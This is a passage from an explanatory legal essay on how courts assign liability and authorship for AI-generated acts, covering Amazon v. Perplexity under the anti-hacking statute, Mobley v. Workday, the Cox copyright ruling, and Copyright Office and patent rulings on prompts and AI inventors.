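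The publisher Ziff Davis raised the issue more directly in a case against OpenAI. It alleged that ChatGPT's users infringed its copyright when they received copies of its articles, and that OpenAI contributed to this infringement. According to the lawyer Barry Sookman, Judge Stein refused to dismiss the claim in December 2025. The judge held that OpenAI could be liable without knowing of specific infringements, and that Ziff Davis had plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew or should have known its users were infringing. Under this theory, the court need not find that OpenAI made the copies, but it must find that the users directly infringed.

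Three months later the Supreme Court made such claims much harder to win. *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent Cox 163,148 notices linking subscribers' connections to infringement. In the period covered by the lawsuit, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

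The Court held that Cox was not contributorily liable. A provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and a copyright owner can prove this in only two ways. The owner can show that the provider induced the infringement, for example by promoting its service for that purpose, or that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to these two grounds. She wrote that a provider could now sell a connection to a customer who admitted that his last provider had cut him off for years of piracy.

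General-purpose chatbots have lawful uses. Arnold & Porter (2026), in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox*, conclude that a developer that knows of misuse should not be contributorily liable unless it also steers users toward infringement. Ziff Davis's claim is now harder to sustain to the extent that it depends on what OpenAI knew.

*Cox* also makes it much less certain that a company cleared of direct infringement under the volitional-conduct rule can be held liable another way. The Second Circuit was comfortable treating Cablevision's customers as the makers of the copies partly because it expected contributory liability to cover a company that deserved blame. Scalia likewise described the rule as directing claims to the right doctrine rather than excusing defendants. If the person who wrote the prompt is now the only direct infringer, a copyright owner may have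 no practical claim against the developer and have to sue individual users. If the developer is a direct infringer, as OpenAI was in Munich, the owner does not need to prove that the developer intended the infringement or even knew of it.

A developer can still be held vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The Supreme Court did not review this doctrine in *Cox*. An AI company that can filter every answer has more ability to supervise than an internet provider does, but a copyright owner would still have to show a direct profit. The music companies in *Cox* failed to show one in the lower court, even though Cox's subscribers paid for their connections.

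Users may end up paying even if courts hold developers directly liable. The National Law Review notes that OpenAI's terms require business users to cover the company's losses from third-party claims over their use of ChatGPT or its outputs.

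## Amazon v. Perplexity and the AI agent as a tool

Courts applying American computer-access law must also choose between the user and the company behind the machine, although the disputed act is entering a computer rather than making a copy. On August 4, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about an AI agent that shops on Amazon's website. It decided that the people who instructed the agent had entered Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity, the agent's developer, probably had not. According to the law firm WSGR, the court was the first federal appeals court to apply the main anti-hacking statute to AI agents.

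### What counts as access

That statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes breaking into computers a crime and lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond what it was authorized to do, thereby obtained information from a protected computer, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Almost any retailer's server is "protected", because the term covers every computer used in interstate or foreign commerce.

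In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. It also held that people who are allowed to view information do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by viewing it for an improper purpose. A year later, in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that a company may collect publicly available data from a website without violating the Act. *hiQ* was of limited use to Perplexity because a shopper's account and the checkout page are behind a password.

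The most dangerous precedent for Perplexity was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Facebook users had voluntarily given Power, an outside company, their login details. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could shut Power out despite the users' permission, and that Power broke the Act by continuing after it received a cease-and-desist letter, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

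### How the Comet Assistant shops

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does. It includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a woman asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, the process goes like this:

1. Her browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with her request.
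3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, which sends any new request to Amazon from her computer.

Perplexity also says that login details stay on the user's computer and never reach its servers, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded it. Amazon also alleges that a Perplexity representative falsely denied that Comet was "agentic". On October 31, in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025)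 told Perplexity to stop using its agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued a few days later.

The word "covertly" refers to Amazon's complaint that it could not tell the Assistant from a human shopper. A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have shown Amazon when the Assistant was active and allowed Amazon to block it.

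### The injunction of March 2026

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant before trial. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favor the order. Chesney found for Amazon on every point, though WSGR notes that she considered liability a close question.

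The judge's main reason followed *Power Ventures*. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she found that Amazon had not authorized Comet's access, whatever permission the user had given, and that Amazon had made its refusal clear in writing. Her short order largely assumed that Perplexity was the one accessing Amazon. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalls having called the order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Act to AI agents.

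The order was due to take effect on March 17, but the Ninth Circuit suspended it that day pending a decision on Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The appeal court's reasoning

Judge Milan Smith's opinion addressed access in two steps. He first asked whether Perplexity communicated directly with Amazon's servers, and found that only the user's browser did. Perplexity's servers exchanged messages with the Assistant, which worked on pages the browser had already displayed.

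Judge Smith also found that Perplexity had not used the Assistant as a tool to get in. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read this to mean a person. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," he wrote. The Assistant therefore could not access anything in the legal sense, and it was the user who gained access with its help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the court held that this did not by itself amount to gaining entry.

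This puts Comet in roughly the same position as any other browser. When someone shops on Amazon with Chrome, nobody thinks Google has entered Amazon's computers, even if Chrome fills in the delivery address. Perplexity similarly argued that none of its computers had ever reached Amazon's servers, and that any intention to enter a password-protected page belonged to the user who had asked for the purchase. The comparison is good for the first and last stages, which take place in the user's browser. It is weaker for the middle, where Perplexity's servers choose which kettle to click on, because the maker of an ordinary browser doesn't make that choice.

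The court supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applied even though Amazon's claim was civil, because the same word, "accesses", also defines the crime. Judge Smith thought that holding Perplexity liable would take the Act far from its purpose of preventing hacking and "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping Perplexity to get in. He doubted that Congress had intended that result for people using a shopping assistant.

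The concern for users is reasonable, and the court's answer does not remove it. If the user is the person who enters Amazon's computers, the user is also the obvious defendant if the entry is unauthorized. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring the same claims against users, which the court did not decide. Users have a fair defense under *Van Buren*, because they are allowed into their own accounts, and breaking a shop's rule about how to browse looks more like misuse than intrusion.

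Amazon also sued under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The act defines access to include "causing input to" a computer. The court accepted that this was broader than the federal definition but said the inquiry still focused on the person who accessed the computer or caused the access, which it again found to be the user. This is the least convincing part of the decision, because Perplexity's servers arguably caused input to Amazon's computers each time they sent the Assistant a command to click. The user also caused that input, but a statute that covers causing access can apply to more than one person.

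### Distinguishing Power Ventures and BrandTotal

The panel could not overrule *Power Ventures*, so it distinguished Perplexity's case on two grounds. First, the 2016 court had concentrated on authorization and, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), had assumed without lengthy analysis that Power accessed Facebook's servers. Second, Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

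*Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision by a federal district court in California, was more helpful to Perplexity. BrandTotal's browser extension, UpVoice 2021, collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The district court found that the extension did not access Meta's servers. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the Assistant was more active than the extension, which only collected data passively. But Perplexity's servers, like BrandTotal's extension, did not communicate directly with the website's servers.

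### The user's command and the route of the data

The conclusion that "the user accessed Amazon" is based on both the user giving the command and the data traveling between Amazon and the user's computer. It is unclear whether either fact alone would have been enough.

If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, logged in with the woman's password and ordered the same kettle at her request, her command would be the same. But Perplexity's computers would be contacting Amazon's after Amazon had told the company to stop. Power did something similar and lost, even though its users had willingly given it access to their accounts. A user's command alone would therefore probably not protect a developer in the Ninth Circuit. The court noted that an agent communicating more directly with a website's servers might lead to liability, and Ropes & Gray advises AI companies that keeping the user's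 device as the point of contact makes a claim less likely.

Suppose that Perplexity, without any command from the woman, uses the browser on her computer to check Amazon's prices for its own purposes while she is asleep. The data takes the same route and Perplexity still does not contact Amazon directly, so the court's first question would get the same answer. But it would be strange to hold that she had intentionally entered Amazon's computers. When a hacker attacks a bank through other people's infected laptops, the owners of the laptops have not attacked the bank. A court would very likely say that Perplexity had used the Assistant as its tool, and so give the opposite answer to the second question.

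The result depended on both the route and the command. Because of the route, Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers directly. The command made the user, rather than Perplexity, the person using the Assistant. Commentators tend to stress one or the other. Ropes & Gray considers it decisive that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, emphasizes that users operate the tool.

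Two shopping agents could thus do the same work for the same customer and put the same load on Amazon's website, but only one developer would face liability, because of where its agent's browser ran. That distinction makes some sense in a law about entering computers, but it has very little to do with how autonomous an agent is. An agent that chose every product itself would pass the first step as long as it worked through the user's browser.

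The court's example, a user who directs the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.com, was also more specific than many real commands. If the user asked only for a kettle and the Assistant picked the shop, she would still have started the process, but it would be harder to say that she intended to enter Amazon's computers in particular. The Act requires intention, and software has none. Stockopedia reports that one of the judges, John Hinderaker, asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" and added that the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

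### Perplexity's share of the instructions

The court said that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on "direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers", as quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The Assistant therefore depended on both the user and Perplexity, and would have bought nothing if either had been missing.

Command dependence can explain why the Assistant was a tool and not the one who accessed Amazon, but it can't explain why the user did and Perplexity did not, because both were giving the Assistant instructions. The word "whoever" doesn't rule out Perplexity either, because the definition the court cited includes companies.

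The user initiated the purchase and described what she wanted, but Perplexity's servers specified most of the steps needed to complete it. The Ninth Circuit looked to the person who started the process, whereas the Singapore judge in *B2C2 v Quoine* had looked to the person who determined how the program worked. The cases can coexist because the Singapore court was deciding what someone knew, while the Ninth Circuit was deciding who had accessed a computer.

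Another judge, Eric Tung, had suggested at the hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on the proper analogy. A closer one might be a car whose owner sits in the passenger seat and names a destination, while a company watches through the car's cameras and steers by remote control. If the car goes through a gate that the company has been told not to enter, the owner has certainly gone through it but the company physically has not, which is roughly what the court held about Perplexity. Most people would still want to know why the company steered the car through the gate.

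Outside court, Perplexity had instead compared its product to hired labor. When Amazon sued, Perplexity accused it of not believing in a customer's right to "hire labor, to have an assistant or an employee", according to Payments Dive. This comparison is appealing marketing, but it suits Amazon's case better than Perplexity's. If an agency sends a human shopper to a store that has banned the agency, the store can turn the shopper away, even though a customer asked for the visit. Perplexity won because the court treated the Assistant as something much less than an employee.

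### The case for Amazon

Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity's servers were not passive when they directed the Assistant through the protected parts of Amazon's store. The court answered that sending instructions is not the same as gaining entry. That answer depends on a narrow idea of entry, since a burglar who guides a remote-controlled machine through a window has arguably entered the house. The court avoided that comparison by treating the user as the one in control, even though she may not have chosen any of the clicks.

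Amazon also said that a shop should be able to decide which businesses deal with it on its customers' behalf. It made this argument most clearly in September, in a dispute over Meta's AI agent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. In Amazon's view, such services should operate openly and respect a restaurant's or an airline's decision about whether to take part. The comparison has some force, because a company that makes purchases for millions of customers affects a shop more than any one customer does. But delivery apps usually place orders through their own systems, while the Assistant works in the customer's browser.

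The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for publishers, filed a brief in support of Amazon, and trade groups for retailers and airlines also filed briefs. Goldman sees merit in Amazon's position, because Amazon had said clearly that it did not want AI agents in its store and website operators need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors. But he expects operators to claim more of that power than they need, and he thinks it would be bad if ordinary people had to check for permission before visiting each website.

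Civil liberties groups shared the second worry. In a brief filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, the ACLU (2026) argued that imposing liability on the Assistant would chill journalism and research in the public interest, some of which relies on automated tools. EFF filed a brief with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). Perplexity framed the dispute as being about customers' right to choose their own AI. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, which customers may never see if an agent shops for them, and complained about "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards" users with (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

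The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said that the Assistant made shopping worse because it might not find the best price or product. The court considered this more abstract than the damage to a shop's reputation when customers receive the wrong goods, and it expected users to blame the Assistant they had chosen. It also found the evidence of cybersecurity risk limited. It concluded that blocking the Assistant would leave shoppers with fewer options and hold back a new technology without good reason.

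The court may have been too confident about whom customers would blame. A customer who receives a stovetop kettle instead of an electric one has to return it to Amazon, and Amazon pays for at least some such returns even if the customer knows whose mistake it was. But the injunction required harm that money could not repair, and damages can cover the cost of returns.

### What the court left open

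Judge Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The decision covers only the meaning of access under the two statutes, based on the evidence available before trial. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's acts in other contexts, including tort, the law of civil wrongs. It acknowledged that a more autonomous agent might lead to a different result. Rijo (2026) says in a trade-press article, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. This is too broad, since the ruling considered two statutes and WSGR lists others that Amazon might try, including the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works.

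Amazon might also rely on contract. In a footnote, the court said that its decision did not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service with users. In *hiQ*, LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban. But hiQ was itself a party to that agreement, whereas Amazon's terms bind its customers. A claim based on those terms would most directly be against the shopper, who is a much less attractive defendant than Perplexity.

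Goldman points to an older case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which Ticketmaster won against the software company RMG on several grounds. As he interprets the disputed facts, ticket brokers ran RMG's software to buy scarce tickets, and RMG helped by passing their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. He suggests that a provider may become legally responsible once it helps its users enough, but that nobody yet knows how much help that takes. He uses *Cablevision* to teach the same question.

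The decision also did not settle Amazon's allegations that Perplexity hid the Assistant and evaded Amazon's barrier. Those allegations bear mainly on whether Amazon had refused permission and whether Perplexity knew it. The court did not have to decide whether the access was authorized, because it had already found that the access was not Perplexity's. The allegations could matter much more in a claim that Perplexity interfered with Amazon's business or its contracts with customers.

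### Events since the ruling

On August 18 Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. Amazon argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may operate on their sites, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). It also called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

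Amazon then relied more on contract. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who used Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent's access "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's store, as the Ninth Circuit held, then the customer's agreement to those conditions is the one that matters.

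The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin reports that it accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted its own directly, the first step of the August decision would no longer hold. Perplexity would then be much closer to the position in which Power Ventures lost, even though the users' commands would not have changed.

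## How specific an instruction must be

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the customer's command helped protect the software company. Customers' commands gave less protection in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an earlier case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Employers chose and used Workday's software, but Workday could still be liable because the employers had allegedly left so much to the software.

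Workday sells human resources software, including tools that screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without getting one. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that mirrored those of the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

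The federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the main claims. She held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it something employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates.

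The alleged legal agent was Workday, not its software, so the ruling is consistent with DeMott's rule that a program cannot be a legal agent. Judge Lin blurred the point, though, by writing of functions delegated to "an automated agent". She relied on a 1982 case about a benefits administrator whose mortality tables led to higher retirement payments for men. The appeals court in that case had asked what job the employer handed over, not how the administrator did it. Lin saw no reason why the administrator should escape liability if it had instead sold the employer a program that did the same calculations.

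### Applying an employer's criteria by rote

Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which Judge Lin distinguished from implementing employers' criteria "in a rote way". The judge did not mean to make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty, the employer has discriminated, but the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider also does not become an agent when an employer uses its service to send rejections.

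All three programs run because an employer wants them to, so initiation does not distinguish them. They differ in how much the employer's instruction specifies. An employer who filters by age has decided who will be rejected before the spreadsheet runs, whereas one who asks for the most promising candidates leaves the program to work out what makes a candidate promising.

Many real instructions fall between these two. Applying a rule to reject anyone without a nursing license is rote. A rule to reject anyone with less than five years of relevant experience sounds equally firm, but the software may have to decide which experience is relevant. The order does not specify how much of this kind of judgment makes a vendor an agent. Judge Lin did not need to decide that, because at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

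The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the overnight rejection might have followed from an employer's own "knockout" criteria, or minimum qualifications. The timing, 1:50 a.m., is good evidence that no human supervised the decision. But it doesn't help much in determining who chose the criteria, because a fixed rule could have rejected the application as quickly as a model that had learned its own criteria.

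### A second defendant

At the hearing, Judge Lin asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college and sells it to employers without telling them. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent, nobody would be. The judge thought Congress had closed this gap by including agents in the definition of an employer. In the Law Commission's example of false messages to investors, adding a defendant would not close the gap, because perhaps nobody had the required state of mind.

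Mobley ran into that problem himself. Judge Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She let his claims of disparate impact proceed, which concern practices that disproportionately disadvantage a protected group, regardless of intent. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it found candidates for employers.

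Holding Workday liable would not excuse the employers, who cannot escape their own duties by delegating them. An open-ended instruction can therefore add a second defendant without releasing the first. This departs from the simple form of command dependence, in which a court traces the machine's act back to a single commander.

In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed as a collective action. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that Workday had to face the California claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), on November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of nationwide classes and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday called itself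 "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said that two companies had built the three disputed features and that each customer switched them on and configured them.

If customers really set the criteria, this is a good defense on the merits as well as an argument against a class action. But according to Mobley's complaint, Workday's website had advertised software that saved time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". A company that advertises its software this way will find it harder to show that its customers made all the decisions.

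### Why a prompt does not make an author

A person whose instruction leaves too much open may also have no copyright in the result. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and the Office regards prompts as essentially instructions that convey ideas, which the system then expresses.

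The main precedents involve people who hired other people. In one, a nonprofit commissioned a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but an appeals court said that suggestions and directions were not enough to make the nonprofit a joint author. In another, a man gave a printer specific, detailed directions for rescaling and printing a collection of maps. He was the author because the printer's contribution was "rote or mechanical transcription".

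Judge Lin also uses the word "rote", and draws much the same distinction with it. If the remaining work is rote, the person giving the instructions has made the decisions. That person gets the credit in the map case, and the software supplier avoids the blame in *Mobley*.

To test the idea, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a professional photo of a "bespectacled cat in a robe reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe". The prompt also included a long list of instructions about weather, lighting and detail. The picture showed a cat with glasses and a pipe but not the highly detailed wood the Office had requested. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, coloring, pose and expression, and gave it a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

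The Office did not think that revising a prompt, even hundreds of times, would change the answer. Effort alone does not qualify a work for copyright, and the Office compared each new attempt to "re-rolling" dice. Choosing the best result does not make the user an author either. Daniel Gervais, a professor who submitted comments, gave the example of someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. The visitor is not the painting's author just because it matches their idea.

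Jason Allen, who sued the Office in 2024 after it refused to register an image, disputes the comparison with dice. According to Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that his prompts were deliberate steps toward an image he already had in mind. The comparison is apt for someone who keeps pressing a button until something attractive appears, but less so for someone who sees the cat facing left, asks for it to face right, and gets that result.

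Midjourney, an image generator, lets users mark part of a picture and have only that part redrawn, for example to turn a path through a meadow into a stream. The Office accepts that such edits may be enough for copyright, depending on the case. *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, objects that this kind of selecting and editing cannot be separated from repeated prompting. The objection is strongest where a system reliably changes only what the user asks it to change, because a user who types "replace the path with a stream and leave the rest alone" then makes the same choice as one who circles the path. The Office's distinction between editing and prompting makes more sense if the system redraws the whole meadow each time.

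Users can also determine part of the result by supplying it. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a face with roses by hand and had an AI system turn it into a realistic image. The Office registered the copyright, but only for the parts of the drawing that remained visible. The registration did not cover the realistic lips or the lighting, which the system had added.

### The opposite result in Beijing

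In *Li v Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that Li was the author of a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li wanted a photographic portrait of a young woman at dusk. The prompts described the light and the woman's skin, eyes, braids and pose. A second list, mostly copied from an online forum, named things to leave out. Li then changed some settings, added more words to the prompts and posted the result online. Liu used it to illustrate a poem, without permission and without the watermark that identified Li's account. The court ordered Liu to apologize and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

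Like the Copyright Office, the court compared the generator to an artist working on commission, but it drew the opposite conclusion. An artist has a will and puts personal choices into the painting, so the artist is usually the author. A generator has no free will and is not a legal person, so the court did not consider it a possible author and concluded that a person had created the picture with a tool. The developer was not the author either, because it had not intended this picture or determined its content.

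This reasoning has the same weakness as the usual inference from command to attribution, since ruling out the machine does not show that anyone else is the author. But the court also required the picture to reflect Li's personal expression. It said that the more specific a user's requests are, and the more they differ from other people's, the more likely they are to reflect personal expression. It accepted that the model had drawn most of the lines and colors, and warned that other cases might be decided differently.

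The Copyright Office and the Beijing court drew opposite conclusions from the variation in a generator's pictures, though what each observed can be true of the same software. The Office entered the same prompt twice, got different pictures and inferred that users lack control. Li changed individual prompts and settings in front of the Beijing judges, got different pictures and persuaded them that those choices mattered.

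But a person can cause a picture to change without choosing how it changes. In one adjustment, Li lowered the "seed", a number that starts the generating process, by one, from 2692150200 to 2692150199, and got another picture. The new number doesn't describe that picture, and Li could hardly have predicted the difference, so this adjustment looks very much like rolling the dice again. The words about dusk, braids and pose are better evidence for Li, because they describe what Li wanted to see.

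Japan's guidelines, as the Copyright Office summarizes them, take a middle position. They consider the amount and content of the instructions, as well as the number of attempts and the user's choice among the results, two factors the Office did not find persuasive.

### Thaler's machines

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, said by contrast that he had played no part in creating the picture he applied to register, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He described it as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". The Copyright Office refused to register it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), a federal district court upheld the refusal because copyright requires a human author and Thaler had disclaimed any role. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which ended Thaler's claim but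 did not endorse the lower court's reasoning.

Thaler also argued in court that he himself was the author because he had built and used the machine. The appeals court did not consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. The court ruled that a machine cannot be the author, but it did not decide how much a person must contribute to qualify as an author.

Thaler also failed to obtain patents. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), he sought British patents for a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of both. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously that an inventor must be a natural person, and that owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to patents for what it had devised. It added that the outcome might well have been different if he had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated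 tool. A US appeals court had also limited inventorship to natural persons in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022).

The British court's remark suggests that Thaler lost partly because he refused to describe his machine as a tool. But that description alone would not have been enough, because a person who uses a tool must still have invented something with it.

### An inventor's instrument

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) adopted the description in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, issued on November 28, 2025. The guidance calls AI systems "instruments used by human inventors" and compares them to laboratory equipment and research databases. They may generate ideas but remain the tools of the person who conceived the invention.

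Under the case law that the USPTO applies, conception requires an inventor to have "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough in the inventor's mind that someone with ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research or experiments.

Suppose a woman asks an AI system to design a kettle spout that doesn't drip, and it returns a shape and an angle that work. On a strict reading, she is not the inventor because she supplied only the goal, and the system can't be an inventor either, so the spout has none. She would qualify if she had worked out the shape herself and used the system only to check how water would flow through it.

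The case is harder if the system proposes twenty spouts, and she sees why one works and improves its rim. The USPTO notes that inventors may use "the services, ideas, and aid of others", which helps her, and she may well have conceived the improvement. But the guidance does not cover whether someone conceives a machine's solution by reading and fully understanding it.

The USPTO may seldom raise this question, because it generally presumes that the inventors named in an application are the real ones. Rich and Borella (2025), on the website Patent Docs, explain that the guidance replaced a February 2024 version although the underlying law had not changed. They see the new guidance as an instruction to examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

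The wording may not help applicants. The 2024 version borrowed a test for joint inventors, which asks whether each person made a significant contribution. The USPTO now applies that test only to inventions with more than one human contributor, so someone working alone with an AI system must meet the full standard of conception, which looks stricter as written. Examiners may still be lenient, but a competitor who later challenges the patent in court will have reason to ask what the inventor actually thought of.

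Calling a machine a tool therefore has less effect in patent law than in a dispute over a purchase. It rules out the machine as an inventor, but the user still has to prove conception.

### Liability without credit

The user who asks for a cheerful song about snow and releases it may be liable if the lyrics belong to somebody else. If the lyrics are new, the Copyright Office's view is that the prompt alone gives her no copyright in them. Similarly, a short command to buy a kettle can bind the user to pay for a model she did not choose, but an equally short command to design a better spout would not make her its inventor.

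Some licenses encourage the same result. The license that Li submitted to the Beijing court disclaimed the licensor's rights in the output and made the user "accountable for the Output you generate and its subsequent uses". Li received the copyright as well as the responsibility, but under the Copyright Office's approach, an American who relied on prompts alone would be accountable for a picture in which she held no copyright.

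The law can consistently hold a person liable for a work without giving her credit for it. Someone who photocopies a novel without permission infringes its copyright and acquires no copyright in the photocopy. This example only partly resolves the difficulty with prompts. The person copying the novel determines every word on the page and gets no credit because none of it is original. Someone who prompts for a song gets no credit because she has determined too little of it, which is also a reason to doubt that she should be blamed for its particular words.

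The purposes of the rules explain this better. If nobody is liable for discrimination or a wrongly delivered order, the person harmed must bear the loss alone, whereas a picture of a cat that nobody owns is free for everyone to use. A gap in liability is therefore harder to tolerate than a gap in ownership, which is a reason to accept a vaguer connection between a person and an act when deciding who should pay.

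Ownership also affects more people than liability does. Liability can fall on several parties, as *Mobley* shows, and a court that includes one too many can often divide the cost among them. Copyright and patents give their owner rights against everyone else. If a one-line prompt were enough to secure those rights, a person could claim thousands of pictures or designs in an afternoon without thinking about any of them in detail, and then sue people who put more effort into producing something similar.

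But these purposes can support different answers. The Beijing court said copyright's core purpose is to encourage creation, and relied on that purpose to protect Li's picture. The Copyright Office considered similar arguments about incentives and found no case for additional protection. A British statute of 1988, which the Office also discusses, gives fifty years of protection to computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats the person who made the arrangements for creating them as their author. That rule assigns credit much as contract law assigns responsibility, by choosing a suitable person even if nobody specified the result.

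Copyright and liability rules serve different purposes, which can justify requiring more control for a copyright than for damages. But the same prompt gives the user the same control in both cases. If one court refuses her a copyright in a song because the generator determined the words, another court should not hold her liable on the ground that she chose them. It would need a different ground, such as her decision to release the song.

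## How statutes and regulators define autonomy

Laws on AI, weapons and self-driving cars must identify the machines they cover, so legislatures have less room than judges to leave autonomy undefined. A judge can decide who bought a kettle or copied a song without defining it. The definitions that legislatures and regulators have written vary widely, but hardly any of them depends on whether a person gave the first command.

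### Systems that wait for input

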